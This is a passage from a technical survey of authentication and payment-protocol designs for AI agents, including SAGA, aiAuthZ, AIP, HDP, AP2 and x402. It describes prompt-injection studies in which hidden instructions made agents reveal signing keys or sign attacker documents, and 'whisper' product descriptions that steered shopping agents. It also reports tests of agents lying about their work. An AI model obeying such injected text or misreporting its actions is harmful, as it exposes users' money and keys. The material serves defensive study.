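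Anbiaee and colleagues were also concerned about MCP's lack of a cryptographic link between a tool's name and the company that provides it. To test the risk, they connected a client to two servers, one from a payment company and one from an attacker, both offering a tool called `payments.authorize_transaction`. They set out to count how often the client would call the wrong server's tool under different rules for choosing between them.

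In this attack, M doesn't need P's credentials for the real payment service. P's client may hold a separate, correctly restricted token for each server and send M only the token meant for M. But P also sends M the payment order. M can answer "approved", and P will then tell the firm that it has paid the supplier, although the supplier never receives the money.

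## 2025 to 2026: designs that authenticate every agent message

MCP and A2A let developers decide whether a request carries any proof beyond a bearer token. Several research designs from 2025 and 2026 instead require every message to carry evidence of its origin, as KQML's designers wanted in 1995. Some compute a fresh proof over each message. Others send the same token with every message, and a thief can do much more with a copy of that token than with a copied proof.

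### SAGA: one-time keys and a central provider

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent's owner control over who may contact it. The owner registers the agent with a central service, the Provider, and uploads a contact policy and a stock of one-time public keys. Each rule in the policy lists some agents and the number of one-time keys they may have. If several rules match, the most specific one applies, so B's owner could allow ten keys to P and two to every other agent at P's firm.

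The keys work through Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each side picks a secret number, x or y, and publishes g^x or g^y, computed modulo a large prime. P raises B's public value to its own secret, B does the reverse, and both arrive at g^xy, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute from the public values. In SAGA, P contributes a long-term key and B a one-time key, and they derive a shared key K from the result:

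1. P → Provider: I want to contact B
2. Provider → P: B's address and certificate, and a one-time public key signed by B's owner
3. P → B, over mutual TLS: P's registration, signed by the Provider, and the one-time key
4. B → P: Enc(K; N, issue time, expiry time, request limit, P's long-term public key)
5. P → B: a request, with the encrypted token from step 4

P repeats step 5 until the token expires or reaches its request limit, and then has to fetch another one-time key.

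P sends the same encrypted token with every request, and nothing in it depends on the request's contents, such as "120 euros" or "account 4471". M can't use a copied token on its own connection, because both agents check each other's certificates and B checks that it issued the token to the agent presenting it. The random value N doesn't prevent replay, because it stays the same for every request that uses the token. Syros and colleagues rely on TLS to stop tampering and replay, and assume that agents reach each other directly at public internet addresses. If a firm puts B behind a load balancer where TLS ends, M can change the account number there, or resend the order until the token expires.

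The request limit is more useful against a rogue agent that copies itself and gives the copy its keys and tokens. B can't tell the two apart, but they share one allowance. When the allowance runs out, they need another one-time key, and B's owner can block them by changing the policy. A lower limit shortens the time they have but requires more frequent contact with the Provider.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider as both the registry of agents and the enforcer of contact policies. Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may watch who contacts whom. If M took over the Provider, M could give B's one-time keys to agents that B's owner had blocked, or turn P away. M would still have trouble posing as P, because P's TLS certificate comes from an outside authority.

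### aiAuthZ: a proof for each instruction

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that does require a fresh proof each time. It stands between an agent and its tools, and it authenticates the person who gives the agent instructions. When the firm's accountant writes to P, the accountant's software sends the gateway the message together with

MAC(accountant's key; user, session, H(message), nonce, time)

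The five fields are in a canonical encoding. The gateway first rejects any message whose timestamp falls outside a 300-second window. It then verifies the MAC before looking up the nonce, so M can't fill the replay store with invented nonces.

The lookup is *atomic*, meaning it checks for the nonce and records it in one step. DPoP servers with a shared replay store also need atomic lookups. If the gateway accepts messages dated up to five minutes in the past or future, it has to keep each nonce for up to ten minutes. Kodathala warns that a firm running several gateway processes without a common store will accept replays while believing it rejects them.

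The MAC covers the accountant's instruction but not the tool call that follows from it. Once the gateway has accepted a message, every tool call in the session must include that message's identifier. If the accountant writes "pay the supplier's invoice", P's language model works out the amount and the account, and no proof connects them to the instruction. The gateway checks them against rules instead, such as a list of known payees. The agent's software identifies itself with a service token, so M could presumably make its own tool calls within the accountant's permissions if it had a copy of that token and the current identifier.

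The gateway holds the accountant's key, so it could also write messages in the accountant's name, as with KQML's shared master keys. Kodathala accepts this in exchange for speed and acknowledges that the gateway's records prove nothing to an outsider who distrusts its operator. If the accountant denies ordering a payment, the firm can't use the MAC to settle the dispute. Anyone who stole the gateway's keys could impersonate every user, as could anyone who stole the secrets stored on an OAuth 1.0 server.

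None of the five fields identifies the gateway. Suppose the firm runs one gateway for testing and another for real payments, and the accountant uses the same key at both. M copies an instruction from the test gateway and sends it to the payment gateway within five minutes. The MAC is valid, and the nonce is not yet in the payment gateway's store. The session identifier may not help, because a gateway assigns a new session to whoever sends its first verified message. The firm can prevent this by issuing a different key for each gateway or by including the gateway's name in the data the MAC covers.

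Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the gateway blocked every dangerous call that the models attempted. Kodathala notes that this result is nearly automatic, because the policy denied those tools to everyone but the owner. A comparison on nine cases from an earlier study of misbehaving agents is more informative. The full gateway stopped all nine, while a version that applied rules without checking the sender's identity stopped only four. In the other five, an impostor requested an action that the real owner was allowed to take.

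In a simulated banking test, the rules also blocked a legitimate payment because the payee was not on the list of known payees. A purchasing agent would often need to make first payments to new payees.

### Delegation: AIP and HDP

Suppose P delegates the payment to a finance agent F, which then calls B. B has to establish that F acts for P and that P acts for the firm. If P shared its own token with F, F could do everything P can, and B couldn't tell them apart.

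Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, uses a chain of signed blocks. Simplified, F's token could contain:

- Block 0, signed by the firm: P may search and pay, up to 500 euros, for 30 minutes
- Block 1, signed by P: F may pay, up to 150 euros, to settle a supplier's invoice

B verifies both signatures and checks that block 1 grants no more than block 0. F can delegate narrower permissions to another agent, up to a maximum depth that the firm sets, but can't expand its own. Prakash chose signatures over macaroons, an older kind of token that holders can also narrow, because macaroons use a shared secret that makes "every verifier a potential forger".

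Prakash made 600 attempts to break AIP, 100 each of six kinds, and AIP rejected them all. The only kind of replay tested used a token that had expired a minute earlier. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent replay while it is valid, and leaves this to TLS and nonces. The tokens are called "invocation-bound", but the signatures cover what F may do, not a particular call. Block 1 names F, but the checks that Prakash describes don't make the sender prove that it is F. If M finds the token in a log within those 30 minutes, M can attach it to an order for account 9999. The 150 euro limit also doesn't shrink as money is spent, so M can spend that amount repeatedly unless B's own software keeps count.

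Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, concentrates on keeping a record of which human approved a task and which agents handled it. The token begins with a signed statement of who approved what, for which session, and until when, which is 24 hours by default. Each agent then adds an entry with its name and what it intends to do. The signature on the third entry, for example, covers

root signature, entry 1, entry 2, new entry

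Each new signature covers the earlier entries and their signatures, so a change to entry 1 invalidates everything after it. B can check the chain offline with only the issuer's public key, the time and the current session's identifier.

HDP relies on expiry and the session identifier to stop replay. Dalugoda argues that a stolen, unexpired token is useful only within its original session, but a thief can still misuse it there. Suppose a session covers a day's purchasing, and during it P sends the token to M's catalogue service. M then presents the token to B. The copied token passes all seven of HDP's checks, which cover the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the order of the entries, their signatures, their number and the session. B doesn't check whether the token was meant for it, whether it has seen the token before, or whether the sender holds any key. HDP records what the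 human authorised but leaves enforcement to the application, so if M attaches the token to its own order, B must rely on its other checks to catch it.

M can read the session identifier too, because HDP signs tokens without encrypting them. B therefore has to learn which session it is in from a source other than the sender, or the check won't stop M.

M can also delete entries from the end of the record. Each signature protects the entries before it, so nothing protects the last entry from removal. If M deletes the last two entries, the rest still verify, and an auditor who has only this copy won't see which agents handled the task last.

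Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes where more security is needed. The next version is due to fix another weakness. The issuer's key currently signs every entry, so an entry shows that the issuer recorded a step but not which agent took it. If the agents hold that key, any of them can also forge the human approval.

### Capability tokens with a challenge

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a check that AIP and HDP lack. A *capability token* states what its holder may do with a particular service. In this design, the token names both the agent and the service, and the service can make the agent prove its identity by signing a random string. M then can't use a copied token by itself.

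The check is optional, and P signs only a random string. If M has stolen P's token for B and runs a service that P visits, it can therefore relay B's challenge to P for signing. As with Singh and Sycara's agents, P should sign a text that states its purpose and names B.

In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent 5,000 dollars to plan a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token that lets it hold seats costing up to 1,500 dollars but not buy them. When the user approves the plan, the coordinator revokes this token and issues one that permits the purchase. The user can also stop everything by revoking the coordinator's token, since the others depend on it.

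If the airline checks the token offline, it can't tell whether the chain has been revoked. It has to ask a server each time to find out, which slows every booking. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually worth accepting. That seems right for payments, which are slow anyway and hard to reverse. AIP instead relies on tokens that last less than an hour, but M may still have time to empty an account before a token expires.

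### Why the language model should not hold the key

All these designs depend on M not having P's key. M can use prompt injection to try to make a language model repeat anything the model has access to. If the key is in a file, the agent's tools can usually read it.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested this with three models. They put the key in an ordinary file and had the agents read documents containing hidden instructions to reveal it. The agents revealed the key in 8 of 36 trials. The researchers then moved the key to a *keystore*, a device that signs data but never releases the key. They used a software imitation for most tests and a real security chip for some. The model then had no key file to read, whatever M persuaded it to do.

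A model can get something signed without having the key by sending a request to a separate program, which decides whether to use the key. Subramanian and Sengupta call such a program a *credential wallet*. They recommend that it return the same response to every request it refuses, so that the model can't work out its rules by trial and error.

M can still persuade the model to request the wrong signature. When agents used the keystore without further checks, hidden instructions led them to sign a document of the attacker's choice in 18 of 108 trials. Sambrook and Sovio reduced this to zero by having the operator register the approved document's digest before the agent read any outside content. The signing program refused any document with a different digest. Payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases.

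This works only if the document already exists. If P still has to find a supplier and write the order, nobody can compute the digest in advance, so the program asks a person to approve the result. Sambrook and Sovio also tried using a second language model to judge whether a request matched the user's instruction. It blocked a substitute document called `appendix_b.txt` every time. When they renamed the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the model didn't block it in any of 60 trials.

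### Four probes of a SAGA session

Sambrook and Sovio based the connection between agent and keystore on SAGA and added the user's exact instruction to the token. Each call carries a MAC computed over a new nonce with a key from the Diffie-Hellman exchange, so a copied token is not enough to make a new call. As they describe it, though, the MAC covers only the nonce, so the document's protection still depends on the registered digest or a person's approval.

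In August 2026, they reported four scripted attacks on this session layer, each run 20 times without a language model:

| Attack | Successes | Average time to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a handshake with a used one-time key | 0 of 20 | 2.17 ms |
| Change one byte of the encrypted token | 0 of 20 | 0.02 ms |
| Replace the user's instruction after the session has started | 0 of 20 | 4.10 ms |
| Sign more often than the token allows | 0 of 20 | 1.49 ms |

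The altered token failed fastest because the program could reject it without contacting the server.

These results show that four checks were switched on and worked. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same attack every time, so neither the 80 runs nor the 600 attempts against AIP count as that many independent pieces of evidence. The probes also left out several relevant attacks: resending a complete signing call, delivering two copies at once, relaying a handshake between honest parties, and changing a document while keeping the MAC.

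A script can test only attacks its author has thought of. A model checker like Lowe's can search for others, but nobody has reported using one on this session layer.

In a load test with 20 agents sharing the real security chip, 67 of 100 signing calls failed because the chip was too slow to sign before the sessions expired at 300 seconds. Longer sessions would prevent these failures but would also give M more time to use a stolen session. With the software imitation of the chip, 20 agents needed an average of only 168 milliseconds per signature, so a firm that tests only with software wouldn't notice the failures.

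### A signed message can still be false

Suppose P signs the message "The accountant approved this payment, and the goods have arrived". B can verify that P wrote it, that nobody changed it, and that it is recent. But the signature is just as valid if the message is false, which can happen when P's model misreads a delivery note or follows an instruction from M.

Ghosh (2026) argues that signing agent messages doesn't help when the sender is the party in doubt, because the signature is made with the sender's own key. In Ghosh's alternative, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a separate program called the *attesting signer* holds the keys instead of the agents. It records the agents' tool calls and signs their messages. When an agent makes a claim, it attaches the records that support it.

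The signer keeps its records in a *Merkle log*, a tree that combines the records' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest remains. The signer signs that digest. To show that a record is in the log, P sends the digests along the record's path through the tree, about 20 for a million records. P can't add or change a record without changing the signed digest.

Leaving out some fields, P's payment request would carry

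Sign(signer's key; P, B, time, nonce, "pay 120 euros to account 4471", claims, evidence, grants)

The *grants* are P's permissions. They must start with a named person's approval, and each agent can pass on only the same permissions or narrower ones. The signer sets the time and the nonce itself, so M can't use P to prepare messages with future timestamps.

B checks each claim and marks it proven, unproven or failed. It never accepts a claim as proven on P's word alone, so if P ran a test itself and reported that it passed, the claim is unproven. If a separate program ran the test and reported the result to the signer, B can accept the claim as proven.

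Approvals need more care because agents name their own tool calls. P could ask the accountant to approve a harmless file read it had named `refund-81-approved`, and later present that approval as permission for a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the approval, the request the person answered, and the action the request was about. B can also require that the approval match the current request. Ghosh added this option after an early test in which the checker accepted an approval of a 5-dollar refund as support for a 50-dollar one.

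PCM's replay rules also cover the loss of the replay store, which many designs don't address. By default, B accepts messages up to 300 seconds old and stores 4,096 nonces per sender. If B discards a nonce to save space, it then refuses any message from that sender whose timestamp is the same as or earlier than that of the discarded nonce's message. If B restarts with an empty store, it refuses everything signed before the restart. Honest agents then have to resend some messages, but M can't use the loss of the stored nonces to replay old ones.

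### What Proof-Carrying Messages caught

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real tools. Of these messages, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All ten relied on evidence that was genuine but out of date. In five, the sender cited a test that had passed but left out that the same test failed after somebody changed the code. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten.

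Ghosh wrote down four hypotheses before the first run. Two failed: that PCM would accept no lies, and that it would prove at least 99% of honest claims with independent evidence. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims, or 97.4%. In the two misses, an agent had truthfully claimed to have reached a website, but the site had answered "page not found" and the log recorded this as an error. The other two hypotheses held. PCM proved no claim based only on the agent's own report, and two separately written checkers agreed on all 926 messages.

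For comparison, a recipient that checked only the PCM signer's signature accepted 643 of the 712 lies. Ghosh's model of HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks accepted 682, because the sender can sign its own lie. These figures support the objection, but they are a poor basis for ranking the protocols. Ghosh chose the lies and built the models from specifications instead of running the real software. Most of the lies were about tests, files, websites and approvals, which HTTP signatures were never meant to verify.

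B can reduce the problem of old evidence by refusing records older than a set limit, but P chooses which records to send, so B can't be sure that nothing has happened since the latest one it received. PCM also doesn't stop a deceived agent from requesting anything its grants allow. Nobody can cancel a grant before it expires, though the signer limits the original grants to 24 hours.

Above all, B has to trust the signer. In the current version, one key signs the messages, the grants and the log. If M steals it, M can forge P's request, the accountant's approval and the evidence for both. Ghosh suggests running the signer under a different user account or on another machine, and having outside witnesses countersign the log. Witnesses would make the evidence harder to forge, but they wouldn't countersign messages or grants.

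The added message size and delay are small for a payment. A message with one claim is about 4 to 6 kilobytes, B needs about a millisecond to check it, and P may have to wait about a second for the signer to update the log.

### What each proof covers

The table lists the facts each design ties to its proof or token. The last column assumes that M has no signing key and that B makes every check the design requires.

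| Design | Content | Sender | Recipient | Session | Time | Nonce | What M can still try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | No | P, with its TLS certificate | B, through its one-time key | No, the token outlasts a connection | Expiry | One per token | Change or resend a request where TLS ends |
| aiAuthZ | The user's instruction, not the tool call | The user | No | Yes | 300 seconds | One per instruction | Send the instruction to another gateway that has the same key |
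| AIP | Only limits on what the agent may do | Named, but not proved when the token is used | No | No | Expiry | No | Use a copied token for its own orders |
| HDP | Only the approved task | The human; agents are named without proof | No | Yes | Expiry, 24 hours by default | No | Use a copied token within the session, or remove the last entries |
| Capability tokens | Only limits on what the agent may do | The agent, if the service sends a challenge | The service | No | Expiry | In the challenge | Relay the challenge through the agent |
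| Keystore with SAGA session | The document, if the operator registered its digest | The agent | The keystore | Yes | 300 seconds | One per call | Persuade a person to approve the wrong document |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | Yes | The agent, as recorded by the signer | B | The agent's run, not the connection | 300 seconds | One per message | Deceive the agent into citing old evidence |

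## 2025 to 2026: payment approvals and one-time permissions

Running P's search request twice gives the recipient a little extra work, but running P's payment request twice loses the firm 120 euros, which it must ask the supplier to return. Changing only the account number sends the money to M, who may withdraw it before anyone compares the records. Several parties also handle a payment, and each sees a different part of it. The shop knows which goods are being bought, while whoever holds the firm's card details knows which card is being used. M must not be able to combine the approval for one purchase with the goods from another. The firm may also have to show an arbiter, months later, what it approved.

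Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise an agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, adds proof of what the agent's user authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a possible attacker. That includes P, so P's signature alone can't authorise a purchase. P also has to present limits that the firm has approved.

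### Open and closed mandates

AP2 calls a signed record of what the user has authorised a *mandate*. There are two kinds, and each can be open or closed:

| Mandate | Open: limits for a future purchase | Closed: one particular purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the shop | Permitted shops and items | This cart |
| Payment mandate, for the payment side | Permitted payees and amounts | This payee, amount and card |

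If the firm's accountant is present at checkout, the accountant approves the closed mandates directly. Suppose instead that the accountant tells P to buy toner from the usual supplier once it costs 130 euros or less, and then goes home. B holds the firm's payment details, a role AP2 calls the credential provider. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who checks what:

1. P drafts two open mandates. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows them to the accountant, who approves them. The trusted surface then has them signed.
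2. The price falls to 120 euros. P fills a cart, and the supplier signs it.
3. P computes the digest of the signed cart, puts it into two closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
4. P → B: the open and closed payment mandates. B checks them and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. P → supplier: the token, with the open and closed checkout mandates. The supplier checks the mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
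6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

Leaving out some fields, the open payment mandate contains:

```
{ "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 13000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ "<the supplier>" ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id":
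        "<digest of the open checkout mandate>" } ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "<P's public key>" } }
```

The closed payment mandate, which P signs, contains:

```
{ "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "aud": "credential-provider",
  "nonce": "83127",
  "sd_hash": "<digest of the open mandate>",
  "transaction_id": "<digest of the signed cart>",
  "payee": "<the supplier>",
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 12000, "currency": "EUR" } }
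```

Amounts are in cents. The `cnf` field identifies P's key, as in a DPoP token, so only P can close this open mandate. The `sd_hash` field ties the closed mandate to that open one. The closed checkout mandate contains the same cart digest as `checkout_hash`, which links the payment to the goods. B doesn't need to see what the firm bought, and the supplier doesn't need the card details, but an arbiter can later use the digest to match the payment to the checkout.

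### M tries a captured mandate

Suppose M copies all four mandates from a compromised gateway. M first presents them at another shop for an order that also costs 120 euros. That shop signed its own cart, which has a different digest, so `checkout_hash` doesn't match and the shop must refuse. The shop also isn't on the list of permitted shops.

M then goes to the right supplier with another cart. The supplier must compare `checkout_hash` with the digest of the latest cart it signed for this order, so this attempt fails too. M would need P's private key to write a new closed mandate for the new cart.

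The protection covers only what the supplier puts in the signed cart, and AP2 leaves the cart's contents to the shopping protocol. If the cart omits the delivery address, M may be able to redirect the firm's toner without changing any digest.

Single use is the weaker part of the design. Suppose M uses prompt injection to make P close the same open mandate twice, for two different carts at the permitted supplier. Each cart is within the limits and has its own digest. AP2 forbids this. After presenting one closed mandate, P must wait for a receipt that rejects it before presenting another. But M has manipulated P, so AP2 relies on ordinary code around P's key to enforce the rule, and requires that the receipts be protected from P's language model. B, the card network and the processor may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If M can bypass the code that guards P's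 key, the firm depends on a check that B may not have implemented.

The rules are stricter for repeated purchases. An open mandate can allow monthly orders up to a total budget, and the verifier must then add up what P has already spent. AIP's spending limit, by contrast, stays at 150 euros no matter how often an agent uses it.

### Runtime checks against replay and lost context

The first version of AP2 had fewer defences against replay. Lan, Kaul and colleagues examined it in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* in February 2026, two months before version 0.2. They were concerned about ordinary agent behaviour as well as theft. Agents retry failed requests, run tasks in parallel and write mandates into debugging logs, where a thief can find them.

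They proposed a gateway in front of the shop that makes two extra checks. The first compares the request with a digest inside the signed mandate:

H(task, agent, shop, permitted action)

The second is an atomic lookup of the mandate's nonce, like the one in aiAuthZ. The researchers tested the checks separately and together, in a simulation with a mock shop:

| What the gateway checks | Same mandate sent again | Mandate taken to another shop or task |
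|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Accepted | Accepted |
| Also single use | Rejected | Accepted |
| Also context | Accepted | Rejected |
| Also both | Rejected | Rejected |

The comparison shows that neither check can replace the other, because M can still be the first to use a single-use mandate, perhaps at the wrong shop, and can get past the context check by repeating a request at the right one. The full gateway stopped every attack, but this is expected of fixed rules and is the less useful result.

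The gateway took about 3.7 milliseconds per request, including 2.5 to verify the signature. In a ten-second test at 10,000 requests a second, its store of nonces reached about 12 megabytes, or about 120 bytes for each of the 100,000 nonces. At that rate, the 60-second window that Lan and colleagues recommend would grow the store to about 72 megabytes, which is still small.

They also describe the gateway as compatible with AP2's existing mandate format. That seems optimistic, because the context check works only if the signer has put the digest into the mandate.

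### Manipulation before anyone signs

Version 0.2 made captured mandates harder to reuse, so an attacker has more reason to influence what goes into them. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to this version across five ways of deploying it. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one deployment and demonstrated all eight in five attacks. They built their own deployment of AP2 because no complete public one existed.

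In one attack, a user asks for a single camera for at most 50 dollars. The shopping agent has a helper that should flag any mandate that exceeds the user's request, but after a careless update it accepts deviations that seem justified. The shop states in its catalogue that a 50-dollar purchase may need authorisation for up to 80, and its price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars with no payee. The agent turns this into an open mandate with an 80-dollar ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The trusted surface presents the difference as room for checkout costs, and the user approves. The shop then charges 80 dollars for the same camera, with valid signatures and every constraint met.

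To prevent this, Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, flag a missing payee restriction, and reject any ceiling above the user's stated limit. These checks don't need a language model, but the last one works only if the user's limit was recorded correctly.

Another attack makes replay possible again by moving P to an older version of AP2. Before a purchase starts, P reads the shop's Agent Card to see which version of AP2 the shop supports. M answers with a card whose address for the AP2 extension has the digit 1 in place of a letter l. If P compares the two addresses loosely, it connects to M's endpoint, which supports only version 0.1, and the purchase proceeds without the newer defences. P can prevent this by requiring an exact match and refusing to fall back to the older version.

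In a third attack, a thief with a stolen card runs a shopping agent that falsely reports that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. AP2 lists this risk information as an optional part of the payment mandate, to be collected by the trusted surface. But in Google's sample code, according to Aviv and colleagues, the agent fills in the field itself and nobody verifies where the information came from. B then releases the payment and the processor skips the identity check.

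The two remaining attacks exploit shared infrastructure. In one, a payments platform stores approvals for all its shops together without recording which shop each belongs to, so one shop can fetch a payment token meant for a rival's customer. In the other, a competitor registers a tool under a name resembling the shop's own price tool and learns the identifiers of live transactions. The competitor then uses these identifiers to call functions reserved for the credential provider.

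These demonstrations show that the attacks work if a deployment has the assumed fault, such as a loose comparison or a shared store, but not how many deployments will have it. The risk scoring is fairly consistent, since eight outside raters reproduced the severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. But the score averages technical severity with a measure of how much the attack depends on agent behaviour, and this changes the ranking. Replaying a mandate scores 8.9 out of 10 for technical severity, compared with 8.3 for poisoning the agent's context. After averaging, replay scores 6.3, a medium risk, and context poisoning scores 7.2, a high one. A firm that fixes only the eight high-rated threats would leave replay for later, which seems a poor choice for a payment system.

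### Whisper attacks: a true signature on a manipulated choice

Louck, Dvir and Stulman, who compared A2A with CORAL and ACP in 2025, studied AP2 in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (September 2026). They put misleading sentences into product descriptions and measured how often a shopping agent acted on them. The tests used Google's unmodified sample agents and the small Gemini models associated with them.

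| Attack | What the product description does | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 45 of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the cart, for example by adding an item | 28 of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | Claims, for example, that the cheaper product has been discontinued | 66 of 90 |

The attacker reached the first two rates after refining the attacks. Vault Whisper rose from 32% to 90% after two rounds of rewording, and Branded Whisper rose from 14% to 56%.

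Selection Whisper is the hardest to stop because it contains no instruction for a model to distrust. The agent reads that the cheap toner is no longer available and sensibly recommends its successor. The attack succeeded between 23% and 73% of the time on seventeen Google models, and larger models were not reliably safer. It succeeded 41% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, often because that model proposed checking the claim with the shop. Training can therefore help, but a shop or bank can't control which model its customers' agents use.

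How the text reached the agent also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest sentence in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all twelve trials when the assistant fetched it from a web page. Shopping agents normally get product descriptions by fetching them.

Louck and colleagues proposed a separate defence for each attack. Against Vault Whisper, the agent receives a single-use token tied to the logged-in session, the cart and the shop, so it no longer chooses whose payment methods to look up. Against Branded Whisper, a program compares the signed cart with a stored copy of the listing the agent saw, and rejects extra items, changed prices and a different payee. Neither defence has to interpret the shop's text, and neither blocked a legitimate purchase in the tests.

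AP2's limits provide part of this protection if someone sets them. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty. In one set of results, AP2's checks would have rejected all 634 redirected payments and all 534 inflated prices if the limits had included a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. The same checks would have accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

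Checking carts against the listing rejected none of 68 successful Selection Whisper carts, because each contained a real product at its advertised price. The remaining defence is to ask the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, which flagged all 68. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had set no budget, but none of the 8 where the user had set one. The rule does not trigger if M offers its product at the lowest price, and it does not protect a user who approves every prompt. Proof-Carrying Messages, which require evidence for an agent's claims, would help only if an independent party could confirm the shop's stock.

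### x402: one payment, two web requests

A mandate limits a payment only if whoever moves the money enforces it. With a card, the issuer can check the shop, the amount and the expiry time before paying. On a blockchain, the only check is by the *token contract*, the program that keeps the balances of a digital currency. It reads the fields that the wallet signed, which do not include a mandate.

Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay for web pages and data in this way, usually with a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. Suppose P wants a market report that costs one cent:

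1. P → server: request for the report
2. Server → P: status code 402, "payment required", with the price and the payee's address
3. P → server: the request again, with Sign(P; payer, payee, amount, earliest time, latest time, nonce)
4. A *facilitator*, a service that submits payments, sends the signed authorisation to the blockchain
5. Server → P: the report

The token contract accepts each nonce once, so M can't make P pay twice with one signature. But the signed text doesn't identify the report, so M can ask the server for a different one-cent report and present P's payment as its own. If the server checks only that one cent has arrived at the right address, it will accept P's payment for M's request. The blockchain's replay store doesn't catch this because the replay happens on the web server, which needs its own record of used payments. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues,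 2026) reports that Ling and colleagues found that most x402 services check only the payee and the amount.

The signature also doesn't name the facilitator. If M copies the authorisation in transit, M can submit it first. The money still goes to the right payee, but the real facilitator's attempt fails because the nonce has been used. The server may treat the payment as failed and not send the report. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on a test network, and You and colleagues later reproduced it with the code of USD Coin, a widely used stablecoin.

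### The gap between a mandate and a wallet signature

You and colleagues gave this problem a general definition. For any signed authorisation, let R be everything that someone holding it could make the blockchain do, and let A be everything that the mandate allows. The *authority gap* is then

R \ A

that is, whatever is possible but not allowed. If it is empty, the signature enforces the mandate exactly.

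They worked out the gap for twelve ways of authorising a payment and nine kinds of violation, and then tried the violations on local copies of the contracts. They ran 106 of the 108 combinations with 300 random mandates each, making 31,800 trials, and every result matched the prediction. Within each combination all 300 trials came out the same, so You and colleagues treat the result as 106 checks. The table gives some of their findings for the violations that matter most here:

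| Authorisation | Can the money go to another payee? | Can a stranger submit it? | Can it pass for another order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending allowance for a named party | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual x402 signature | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with a digest as the nonce | No | Yes | No |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | No | No | No |
| MandateLock, the researchers' own contract | No | No | No |

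The third row is a neat repair that requires no change to the currency. The payer chooses the nonce, and the token contract checks only that it is unused. P can therefore use a digest of the mandate's terms, including the order number:

nonce = H(payee, amount, order, time limits, ...)

The server computes the same digest from its own offer and accepts the payment only for that order. If P buys the same report again, the second order needs its own number. Otherwise the nonce will be the same and the contract will reject the payment.

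To exclude strangers as well, P has to pay an intermediate contract that accepts the authorisation only from the named facilitator and forwards the money immediately. MandateLock does this, and it rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in a further test. A payment through it cost 0.09 cents, compared with 0.07 cents for an ordinary x402 transfer. The 0.02-cent difference is small, but half of the payments the researchers observed were for about half a cent or less.

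You et al. also sampled 26,653 payments made with signed USD Coin authorisations on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, between May and November 2026. In 98.7% of them, anybody who obtained the signature could have submitted it. At the time of payment, the typical signature was valid for another five minutes, and 0.6% were valid for more than 30 days. In a subset chosen to compare equal periods, 40% of payments overlapped with another that had the same payer, payee and amount, so a server that checks only payee and amount couldn't tell them apart. The researchers measured opportunities for theft and mistaken delivery, but did not observe either. A server that tracks nonces would not confuse the orders.

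AP2 can settle purchases through x402, so this gap also affects AP2's mandates. You et al. recommend including the cart's digest in the wallet signature itself.

### When the legitimate agent pays twice

A double payment can happen without M. If B's confirmation gets lost, P may send the order again with a new nonce and signature, as with retries under DPoP, and B will pay again. A language model makes the repeat harder to recognise because it may word the second request differently.

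In an August 2026 study, agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of 10,152 runs, or about 40%, mostly after a lost acknowledgement or a timeout. Single-use tokens did not block the repeated action when it came with a fresh token, because the limit applies to each token separately and P can obtain another. Lan and colleagues' gateway has the same weakness if P can get a second single-use mandate for the same purchase.

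AP2's rule about receipts should prevent this where software enforces it. P may present a second closed mandate only after getting a receipt that rejects the first. A missing receipt does not count as a rejection, so if none arrives, P has to find out from B or the supplier what happened to the first payment.

The remedy in the August study was a durable record of completed actions. A replay store answers the question "Have I seen this message?", while this record has to answer "Have I already done this?" B therefore needs an identifier for the purpose of the payment, such as the firm's name with the supplier's invoice number, which stays the same however P words the request. A simple version works like this:

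1. B receives the request and looks up the identifier.
2. If there is no entry, B writes "started" in the same atomic step.
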